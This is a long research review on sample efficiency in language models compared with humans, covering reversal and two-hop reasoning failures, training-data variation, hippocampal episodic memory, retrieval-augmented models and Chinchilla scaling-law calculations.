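"Alice's husband is Bob" sets the score at the top right, and the two empty sentences set the scores for Alice given Alice and Bob given Bob. No sentence sets x, but gradient training of such a network tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity. For x between 0 and 1, the norm here is √(4 + (1 − x)²), which is smallest when x = 1, so the simplest table also links Bob to Alice. Without the empty sentences, the simplest table has x = 0.

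The proof assumes that the network already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, so the method relies on earlier learning. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

Another remedy is to train the model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that a model trained this way could reverse 86.4% of facts about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the half of the fact that the reversed question asks for. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that it stored them as two separate facts, although the study could not rule out a more complicated link. Both remedies change what the model must predict during training without adding parameters.

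### Combining two facts

To answer the question about the river, the model has to find Tesk and then use it to find the Luma. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They used 30 wordings of each question and answer. For practice, they also included hundreds of solved examples of questions that combined two facts about other people.

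The models learned the individual facts, but did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born without writing any intermediate steps. They did well if they could first write that Russ's spouse was Hay. Balesni and colleagues suspect that training on the first fact stores "Hay" in a form the model can give as an answer but can't use as a question to look up her birthplace. Writing the name down would convert it into a form that works for the lookup.

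Models failed less often when one of the facts came from pretraining. After learning an invented person's favourite programming language, a model could name that language's creator about 20% of the time. It could recall nearly all the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored around 65% if it had always combined them.

Newer models combine familiar facts much better. The post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. A meaningless list of numbers helped Gemini by giving it more room to compute. The post does not separate the effect of model size from that of better data or training.

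There is some evidence that scale helps models use the facts they can recite. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models answered one-step questions about birth years almost perfectly, but only those with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on the two-step version. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of these models' advantage over guessing. Scale may eventually solve this part of the problem, but it may not do the same for every kind of inference, since even the largest GPT-3 model failed on reversals.

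### What different wordings add

In an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed how the wording of repeated text affects what a model can do with it. They wrote biographies of 100,000 imaginary people, each giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. After pretraining models on all the biographies, they fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

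When each person had one fixed biography, the models memorised the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the text. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes over the text did not solve the problem.

Limited capacity cannot explain this. The largest model had 682 million parameters, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store about 24,000 bits per person, while the facts about each person amount to only about 50 bits. The model memorised every example, yet it could hardly use what it had memorised.

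The wording and order of the sentences made an enormous difference:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One fixed text | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order of facts | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a simple classifier could read each fact from the network's internal state as the network processed a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed text per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned to link the employer to the combination of birth date, birthplace, subject and university. That is enough to recite the biography, but a question that gives only the person's name leaves those details out. When the model had trained on five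 shuffled versions, the classifier could identify the employer from the name alone nearly every time.

Different wordings therefore help the model learn which part of a text matters. If the surrounding words change every time, only the name consistently predicts the employer. Repeating the same text word for word strengthens accidental cues from the surrounding words along with the useful one.

When some of the imaginary people had several varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about those who had only one. This fits the idea that humans can use a fact after one exposure partly because they have already seen thousands of similar facts in many forms.

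#### Restating a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of uses. They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained some models repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

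The researchers then asked the model new questions, some of which only required it to recall or rephrase the fact. An application question asked how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, a composition question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and a counterfactual question asked how the metal differs from ordinary ones. Lenient marking accepted any answer that stated the fact, while strict marking required the right conclusion. For the vessel question, saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C would pass lenient marking, but strict marking required saying that the vessel would melt.

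Models given repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. For models given varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. The repeated-statement models made most of their extra errors on the application, composition and counterfactual questions, where they often stated the fact but didn't draw the right conclusion.

Two controls support the result. Increasing the repeated training from 24 to 192 steps did not consistently improve performance on those three kinds of question. Training on 24 different recall questions and restatements, with no worked consequences, still cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the varied examples were not simply giving away the answers.

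The advantage also lasted. After learning twenty facts in sequence, the models correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones if all the training was varied, and 1% if it was all repetition. Part of this difference may arise because repeating one sentence changes the parameters more, and so disturbs other knowledge more. Most of the facts contradicted what the models had already learned, so the results might differ for facts that fit with it.

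Varied wordings do not help with every use of a fact. Thirty wordings in one order did not help models answer reversed questions, and thirty wordings of two invented facts did not let models combine them without written reasoning. The composition questions about Zorvathine were easier in one respect, because models had already learned the other fact they needed, such as the temperature of liquid nitrogen, in pretraining.

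Step 4 of the memorisation argument includes the number of exposures to a fact but not how much they vary. It would be more accurate if it also required the training data to present the fact in enough different forms for the model to separate it from its surroundings, and sometimes in the same direction in which the model will later have to use it. A larger model may need fewer exposures to store each form, but extra parameters do not supply forms that are missing from the data.

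### The same facts in the prompt

The reversal and combination failures look less serious if a model can learn flexibly from its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with learning from the prompt by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information each way.

The fine-tuned model scored near zero on multiple-choice questions about reversed facts about fictional celebrities, while the model with all the facts in its prompt was nearly perfect. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose names that had come last in its training sentences. The model also did much better on syllogisms with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. For example, it had to infer from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

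Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a richer set of facts about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this dataset, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from other facts. Neither method did well when the model was given only the larger group a category belonged to and had to infer the category's other properties. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, but others had already found the separate effects in several models.

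To remedy this, the researchers put the information in a model's prompt, had the model write out rewordings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one with the facts in its prompt, and sometimes better. The added text came from further computation on the original information and contained no new information about the invented world. Some of the many exposures that training seems to need could therefore come from the learner itself. The number of times a learner meets a fact in the outside world would then be a poor measure of how often it trains on that fact.

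### When the text leaves the prompt

In-context learning is a strong objection to the claim that language models cannot learn quickly, especially since models can also follow chains of facts in a prompt. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly without written reasoning when the prompt included the relevant tables and repeated them along with the question.

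The reply fails for anything the learner has to keep after the text is gone. Nor can everything stay in the prompt, because a prompt of a million tokens would hold less than half a percent of the language a person hears by adulthood. Lampinen and colleagues also found that facts interfered with one another as the prompt grew, which is partly why they included only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets.

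Training can move knowledge from the prompt into the parameters, but loses much of it. O'Neill and colleagues had one copy of a model answer with a fact in its prompt, then trained another copy to give the same predictions without the fact. After training on twenty facts, these models correctly answered 13% to 31% of questions about the earlier ones. Models trained directly on varied examples did better, but still got only about 46% of application and composition questions right from their parameters, compared with 77% when the researchers put the facts back in the prompt.

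Developers can instead save the text and put it back in the prompt when it is relevant. *Latent learning* (2025) suggests that human episodic memory may do something similar, by making past experiences available for uses nobody anticipated at the time. But the saved text helps only if the system finds the right passage. In grammar tests, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) found that retrieving stored examples narrowed the performance gap between sentences with common words and sentences with rare ones, but did not close it.

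## Does episodic memory explain how people learn from so little?

Episodic memory probably explains how people can remember an arbitrary fact after one exposure, but not how they learn a language from so few words. Some people have had a very poor memory for events since early childhood, yet they learned to speak, read and reason roughly as well as other people. The leading theory of how brains store episodes only partly supports step 3 of the memorisation argument. On that theory, people remember single events because of a specialised part of the brain, not because they have so many synapses in total.

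### Why a brain might need two learning systems

Surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards he had profound difficulty remembering new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation. His intelligence and older memories seemed intact.

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the neocortex learns slowly from many experiences, while the hippocampus and the areas around it quickly store individual ones. In their theory, the hippocampus later reactivates a stored event in the neocortex repeatedly, changing the neocortex's connections a little each time, until the neocortex can recall the event without the hippocampus. This would explain why HM kept his older memories.

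The reason for learning slowly is partly statistical. Suppose a child estimates how likely a dog is to be friendly, and updates the estimate after meeting each dog:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a friendly dog and 0 for a hostile one. If the estimate is 0.95 and the next dog is hostile, a learning rate of 0.01 lowers it to 0.94, while a learning rate of 1 lowers it to 0. The larger step makes the estimate match the latest dog exactly, but it erases everything the child learned from the others. But the child has good reason to remember that one dangerous dog. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), an update of the theory, uses a similar example to argue that an animal needs both kinds of learning.

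The other reason is interference. McClelland and colleagues trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, for example that a robin can fly. Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. Trained on the penguin alone, the network learned quickly but also began to treat other animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Mixing the penguin in with the old facts made the network learn more slowly, but did very little damage to what it had already learned.

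People suffer much less from this problem. In one experiment, people learned a list of word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel", followed by a second list that gave each first word a new partner, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. A network given a similar task lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

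These networks were tiny, however. Huang and colleagues found that updates for common and rare tasks interfere much less in larger language models, so a brain-sized network might have less need of a separate store. The theory explains why a second system would be useful, but it doesn't prove that a very large network would need one.

### How the hippocampus stores an event

The hippocampus seems to avoid interference by using very few neurons for each event. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 7–10% of neurons are active at any moment in the entorhinal cortex, through which most information enters the hippocampus. In the dentate gyrus, the next stage, the figure is only 0.5–1%. Two random patterns share on average a tenth of their active neurons if each uses 10% of the neurons, but only a hundredth if each uses 1%. The brain can therefore greatly strengthen the connections for one event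 without disturbing the others much. The strengthened connections also let part of a pattern reactivate the rest, so the sight of a watering hole can bring back the memory of meeting a lion there.

The likely mechanism is long-term potentiation, in which synapses become stronger after the neurons on either side fire almost together. McClelland and colleagues report that this change can last for days or weeks in the rodent hippocampus. *Oscillations and Episodic Memory* describes it as the way the hippocampus learns from one exposure, or at most a few. According to *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, memories learned this quickly also decay quickly, because new memories overwrite older ones.

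Long-term potentiation is good evidence that hippocampal synapses can change quickly and stay changed. It is weaker evidence that one ordinary event changes them enough to store a memory, because experimenters usually produce it by stimulating nerve fibres electrically. McClelland and colleagues themselves accepted that a memory might need several repetitions.

Behavioural experiments test this more directly. Seeing an arbitrary pair of words once affects how healthy people later complete a word fragment. McClelland and colleagues report that people with profound amnesia show no such effect after one exposure, though they can after several. This supports step 3 for facts that follow no pattern.

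The theory doesn't support the idea that a high synapse count makes such learning possible. The neocortex has most of the brain's synapses, but in the theory it is the slow learner. The fast learner represents events in compressed form with far fewer neurons, and Kumaran and colleagues mention its limited capacity as one reason it could not be the only learning system.

Spare neurons do help the hippocampus, but only because the circuit keeps most of them silent. In rodents, about 200,000 entorhinal neurons send signals to about a million neurons in the dentate gyrus, 99% of which stay silent each time. If half of them fired each time, the circuit would mix events together. Adding parameters to a language model would not automatically make its activity this sparse.

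### Replay

When a rat runs through a maze, certain neurons in its hippocampus fire in sequence as it passes different places. Later, while the rat rests or sleeps, the same neurons fire again in the same order but about 20 times faster. Kumaran and colleagues say that the hippocampus can replay one event many times in a single sleep. When experimenters disrupted the bursts of activity in which these replays occur, rats were worse at forming lasting memories.

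The neocortex may therefore be exposed many times to something the animal experienced once. Replay can also rearrange experience, for example by joining parts of different routes into a shortcut the rat has never taken. This might give the brain some of the variety that language models need before they can use a fact, although nobody has shown that it does so for facts in people.

Replay is too slow to account for the whole difference in data. At 20 times normal speed, eight hours of uninterrupted replay would cover 160 hours of experience, or ten waking days. If human replay is equally fast and samples experience evenly, it could increase a person's exposure to language about tenfold. The real increase would be smaller, because replay comes in short bursts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 120,000 times as many tokens as a person hears by adulthood, so even a tenfold increase would leave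 a roughly 12,000-fold difference.

The brain could replay a few important events much more often by neglecting the rest. Kumaran and colleagues think it does, because rats' brains are more likely to replay places where the rats found rewards. That would help a child learn from one encounter with a frightening dog, but the brain couldn't replay all the speech the child hears more often by this method.

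### When one trial is enough

Experiments with rats show how much one-trial learning can depend on earlier learning. Kumaran and colleagues describe rats that learned where to find food in an arena, with a different flavour indicating each location. The rats took several weeks to learn the first six pairs of flavours and places. They could then learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each. Rats with the same amount of training did not learn this quickly when the new pairs were in an unfamiliar arena.

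Removing the hippocampus just before the new pairs were introduced severely impaired learning, but removing it two days afterwards left the memories intact. The neocortex had apparently stored the new pairs within two days, much faster than the original theory predicted.

McClelland reproduced this pattern in a simulated network already trained on facts about animals. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, without losing what it had learned before. It learned much more slowly about a bird that could swim but not fly, even with the same learning rate. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to say that the speed of learning in the neocortex depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge.

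This weakens the contrast in step 3 between people who store examples and models that gradually absorb concepts. Part of people's fast learning may happen in the gradual system once it has a suitable framework. Chang and colleagues did not find that language models similarly learned faster as pretraining went on, but they did not compare facts that fitted what the model had already learned with facts that contradicted it.

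### Growing up without episodic memory

Some children who can barely store episodes still learn well at school, which suggests that people don't learn mainly by storing and retrieving episodes. In 1997, the neuropsychologist Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus, one at birth, one at age 4 and one at age 9. According to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, a critical review, their hippocampi were between 43% and 61% of normal size, and they did very badly on standard tests of remembering stories and pictures. Yet they attended mainstream schools and, according to *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

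Researchers now call this condition developmental amnesia. One well-studied patient, Jon, lost about half the volume of both hippocampi after a lack of oxygen around birth. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he stayed at a normal school until he was 18, had a verbal IQ of 108 and performed normally on language tests. The condition is still a serious disability. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes children who reach the usual early language milestones but get lost in familiar places and cannot give a reliable account of their day.

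Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, call this a conundrum because the patients form general knowledge from events they cannot remember. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) defended the explanation that the hippocampus is needed for remembering one's experiences but not for acquiring facts.

These children grew up with roughly the same amount of speech and schooling as others, which matters for sample efficiency. Their parents and teachers may have repeated things more often, but nobody could have spoken to them a thousand times as much. Even if poor episodic memory made each fact much harder to learn, they still acquired normal language from about as many words as other children hear.

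#### How much did they lose?

The damage was not complete, so the remaining tissue might have stored some episodes. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* suggests that losing about 40% of the volume may mean losing nearly all of the neurons, which would make the surviving tissue much less useful than its size implies.

A bigger problem for critics of step 3 is that Jon did well on some recognition tests, although he was very impaired on recall tests. The cortex around his hippocampus appeared to be intact, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that some of this tissue may learn faster than other parts of the neocortex. Developmental amnesia may therefore remove the ability to relive an event but leave some ability to learn from it quickly.

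People whose brains were damaged in adulthood do worse. McClelland and colleagues report that these people have trouble learning arbitrary new facts, even when they don't have to remember where they learned them. Perhaps a young brain can adapt in ways that an adult one can't. Adults with amnesia do much better when the task is to find a pattern. After studying a set of examples, they were as good as healthy people at judging whether new items belonged with the examples.

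Even this result is open to dispute. Kumaran and colleagues point to models in which memories too weak to support good recognition still allow nearly normal generalisation, because a judgement about a category can combine many weak traces. So a patient who fails a memory test might still be relying on episodic memories to generalise.

#### How fast do such patients learn?

The title of *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, a study of one person with childhood-acquired amnesia, suggests that the condition mainly slows learning. *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* discusses experiments with fast mapping, in which people work out what a new word refers to after one or a few presentations. The method gave people with developmental amnesia no advantage at first, but their memory improved after a delay while healthy people forgot, which helped the patients catch up.

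Some researchers have reported that adults with hippocampal damage can also learn by fast mapping, which would be an exception to the theory. Others have challenged the finding, and later learning may easily disrupt the memories. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that people can learn arbitrary facts from one exposure without a hippocampus. Together, the patients' results suggest that episodic memory helps people learn facts faster, but they don't measure how much faster.

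### Forgotten childhoods and exceptional memories

Nearly everyone learns rapidly in early childhood despite having poor episodic memory. Most adults remember almost nothing from their first few years, which psychologists call childhood amnesia. *When the brain, but not the person, remembers* notes that infants learn a vast number of concepts and words in this period. They can copy an action they saw earlier but forget it sooner than older children would. Lasting memories of events in their own lives emerge between the ages of about 3 and 7.

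This is hard to reconcile with step 2, which implies that young children should remember episodes better than adults, since they seem to have more synapses and much less experience. Gwern finds it puzzling that they forget so much instead.

However, an episode can be useful even if the child later forgets it. A memory that lasts a week can guide behaviour during that week, and replay can transfer some of it to the neocortex before it fades. Gwern also mentions evidence that early memories leave traces, such as faster recognition of a blurred picture. Childhood amnesia suggests that people can learn a great deal without keeping episodes for life, but it doesn't show that they can learn without storing episodes at all.

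Some people, at the other extreme, remember far more than usual. Gwern retells the story of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised every book his parents read to him at 16 to 20 months old, but as an adult could not explain many common proverbs. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian who seemed to remember everything he saw or heard. Shereshevsky struggled with figurative language and had trouble recognising faces, apparently because he remembered exactly how each had looked before. Gwern also cites a review of about 100 well-described savants (people with both a disability and an extraordinary talent) in which the highest IQ was 114.

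Such cases are poor evidence that too much memorising gets in the way of abstraction, although Gwern takes them as a sign of it. Writers choose these people because their combination of talent and disability is striking, and the account of Peek's infancy depends on what his family remembered. Many savants also have brain injuries or developmental conditions that could cause both the talent and the disability. John von Neumann could recite pages of books, and few people would call him bad at abstraction, since he was one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century. Gwern wonders, though, whether von Neumann's memory limited his originality.

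People with highly superior autobiographical memory, who remember the days of their own lives in unusual detail, would make a better test. According to Gwern, they forget less than other people but are no better at learning new material. If careful studies confirm this, remembering more episodes does not by itself make someone learn faster.

### Giving a language model a store of examples

Liu and Kim tested a rough equivalent of episodic memory by giving two versions of GPT-2 a searchable store of training text. The smaller model had 124 million parameters and was trained for ten epochs on 50 million words meant to resemble what a child hears, although 61% of those words came from film and television subtitles. The larger had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text.

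For each token in the stored text, the store contains that token and a list of numbers representing the model's internal state just before it. To predict the next token in a new sentence, the system finds the stored states nearest to the current one, usually 16 of them, and gives each a weight:

weight = e^(−distance ÷ temperature)

The temperature is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The store's probability for a token is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples continuing with that token. The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction:

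final probability = 0.25 × store's probability + 0.75 × model's probability

Suppose a sentence begins "The otters that the heron watched", and the model wrongly gives "is" a higher probability (0.5) than "are" (0.4). With a temperature of 1, three stored examples at distances of 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05. If the two nearest continue with "are" and the third with "is", the store gives "are" a probability of 0.91 and "is" 0.09. The final probabilities are 0.53 for "are" and 0.40 for "is", which corrects the error.

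Liu and Kim gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the grammatical one got the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. They compared sentences made of common words with sentences made of rare ones:

| Model and construction | Rare words: alone | Rare words: with store | Common words: alone | Common words: with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, subject–verb agreement | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
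| Smaller, wh-questions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Smaller, relative clauses | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Larger, subject–verb agreement | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Larger, wh-questions | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Larger, relative clauses | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The biggest gains were on relative clauses with rare words, where both models had scored below 0.5. Averaged over the three constructions, the store raised accuracy on rare words by 14 percentage points in the smaller model and 15 in the larger one. Accuracy on common words fell by about 1 point in the smaller model and rose by about 2 in the larger. The models still did better with common words than with rare ones in every case.

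#### Finding the right examples

The store helped mainly when it returned sentences with the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Examples with similar meanings helped little and often made performance worse. For rare words, randomly chosen examples with the right structure worked at least as well as the most similar examples without that structure. This makes sense because a sentence about otters and herons is little help in choosing a verb form unless it also contains a relative clause.

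The smaller model was much worse at finding such examples. When it processed a relative clause with rare words, only 15% of the retrieved examples contained a relative clause, compared with 70% for the larger model. The child-like text may contain fewer relative clauses. But the system searches by comparing the model's internal states, so a model that represents grammar poorly will also retrieve worse matches. Good retrieval therefore depends partly on the slow learning it is meant to supplement.

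The models also did better on rare words with 16 retrieved examples than with one, for all three constructions and both model sizes. With 1,024 examples they did worse again, probably because many of the extra examples were irrelevant. The store let the models combine evidence from several sentences, whereas step 3 describes learning a concept from a single example.

Storage space matters in this system. The smaller model uses 768 numbers to represent each state, so storing all 50 million words of its training text would take at least 38 billion numbers, about 300 times the model's parameter count. This gives some support to the idea that a learner with a lot of room can get more from the same text. But the room is in a separate memory with its own search method, and ordinary training would not turn 38 billion extra parameters into such a memory.

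The store reduced the average loss modestly, by about 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one. Liu and Kim cite a 2025 study in which this kind of store did not improve the prediction of rare words in ordinary text. Their own results are for three English constructions and two old models, so they show that stored examples can help models with grammar but don't show that people rely on them for it.

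### What is left to explain

Episodic memory may also help people combine facts. Kumaran and colleagues describe experiments in which people learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C, then have to link A with C. The hippocampus seems to be involved. In one model, A reactivates the memory of A with B, and the output returns to the hippocampus as a new cue that retrieves B with C.

A question-answering program they discuss works similarly. Asked where the milk is, it finds the sentence "Joe left the milk", uses it to find "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "the office". The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could not link two new facts like this without writing out the intermediate step. A searchable memory could therefore help a model both store a new fact and use it.

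Episodic memory contributes substantially to learning facts that no rule could predict, such as a stranger's name or where someone parked a car. It would matter in jobs that require remembering yesterday's instructions, and engineers can add a similar memory to a language model of any size.

But the gap between how much data people and models need is widest for language itself, and people with developmental amnesia become fluent from an ordinary amount of speech. According to the theory of two learning systems, most of that knowledge ends up in the neocortex, where it builds up gradually through small changes. The neocortex is also the part of the brain that learns most like a language model, so the theory doesn't yet explain why the neocortex needs so much less language than a model does.

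## How much data would a brain-sized model save, according to scaling laws?

According to the most widely used scaling law, a model with unlimited parameters would need only about seven to nine times less text than a compute-optimal model to predict text equally well. A leading model is trained on more than 100,000 times as much language as a person hears. If the law holds at the scale of the brain, size can explain only a small part of that difference. But nobody has trained a network with a ratio of parameters to text close to the brain's, and the law describes how well models predict text, which people are bad at.

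### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the final loss, L, of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data.

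The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results. An earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It took the same amount of computation to train as Gopher and did better on nearly every test.

The formula makes larger models more sample-efficient in the sense that they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. For a loss of 2.0, it gives these figures:

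| Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | No amount is enough |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion |
| 100 billion | 370 billion |
| 1 trillion | 210 billion |
| 100 trillion | 150 billion |
| Unlimited | 140 billion |

Step 5 of the memorisation argument, that bigger models get more out of the same text, is therefore correct. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters cuts the data needed by a factor of about 5, but going from 100 billion to infinity cuts it by a factor of less than 3. More parameters reduce only the size term, and once that is close to zero, the only way to lower the loss is to reduce the data term.

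### The saving from unlimited parameters

How much data a larger model saves depends on the model we start from. A natural choice is a compute-optimal one. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so adding 1% to the parameters and removing 1% of the tokens leaves the amount of computation almost unchanged. The size term then falls by about 0.34% and the data term rises by about 0.28%. The trade is worth making until the two changes cancel out, which happens when

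a × size term = b × data term

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. Under this condition, the size term is b/a times the data term, so their sum is (1 + b/a) times the data term.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term disappears, so the data term can grow to (1 + b/a) times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Because the data term is B/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

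(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

With unlimited data, a model could be about 10 times smaller (a factor of (1 + a/b)^(1/a)) and still have the same loss. Here 1 + a/b, about 2.2, is the sum of the two terms divided by the size term. It is easy to use this number by mistake when calculating how much data a larger model would save.

### Do other fits give a different answer?

The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' graphs, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One reason was rounding. The unrounded value of b was 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The other was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which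 Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The new constants agree with the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues followed that rule for Chinchilla, although their own constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, unlimited parameters reduce the data needed by a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on a different collection of web text, with a and b both equal to 0.353, and this also gives a factor of 7.1.

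Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object to the form of the equation as well as its constants. Adding separate terms for size and data assumes that extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much data the model has. In two large sets of training runs, they found that this was false, and that the formula's errors were largest when a model had very many or very few parameters for its data. They suggest a formula with one more constant:

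L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. The best values of k for the two sets of runs were between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new formula's predictions were generally 1.5 to 3 times more accurate. When k is below 1, extra parameters help less if a model is short of data, so we should expect a brain-sized model to save slightly less data.

The saving from unlimited parameters is still (1 + b/a)^(1/b), because two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. The exponents change, however:

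| Fit | a | b | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.35 | 0.35 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier project's runs, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| The same runs, k = 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own runs, k = 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
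| The same runs, k = 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The saving is small because of the measured exponents, not because of the algebra. If a and b were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 1,000, and if both were 0.05, by a factor of about a million. None of these fits has exponents close to those values.

### Starting from a model that is too small

Extra parameters help a model more when it is far too small for its data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Companies train small models for this long because small models cost less to run.

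With the original constants, this model's size term is 0.175 and its data term is 0.084. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term, so the data term could grow 3.08-fold, to the sum of the two, without raising the loss. The model would then need 3.08^3.57, or about 55, times fewer tokens, which is about 270 billion instead of 15 trillion. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, it would need about 166 times fewer, or 90 billion. The reduction is larger because the corrected data term is much smaller at 15 trillion tokens, so most of the model's reducible loss is due to its size.

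This is the most favourable case for explaining the gap by size. Fifteen trillion tokens is 75,000 times a person's 200 million. With unlimited parameters, the ratio would fall to between 450 and 1,350. Measured in factors of ten, size would account for between a third and a half of the gap. But much of the gap exists only because engineers chose to keep the model small.

Enlarging the leading models would reduce their data needs by a smaller factor. Suppose one has 5 trillion parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens, in line with outside estimates. With 100 trillion parameters, it could reach the same loss with 2.2 times less data using the original constants, or 4.7 times less using the corrected ones. Either way, it would still need more than 20 trillion tokens.

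### A brain-sized model with a person's language

We can also put the brain's size and a person's 200 million tokens directly into the original formula, and compare the result with Chinchilla:

| Model | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ parameters, 2 × 10⁸ tokens | 1.69 | 0.007 | 1.946 | 3.64 |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

A loss of 3.64 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 2.6%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla. The corrected constants give losses of 3.74 and 1.97, so the difference hardly changes.

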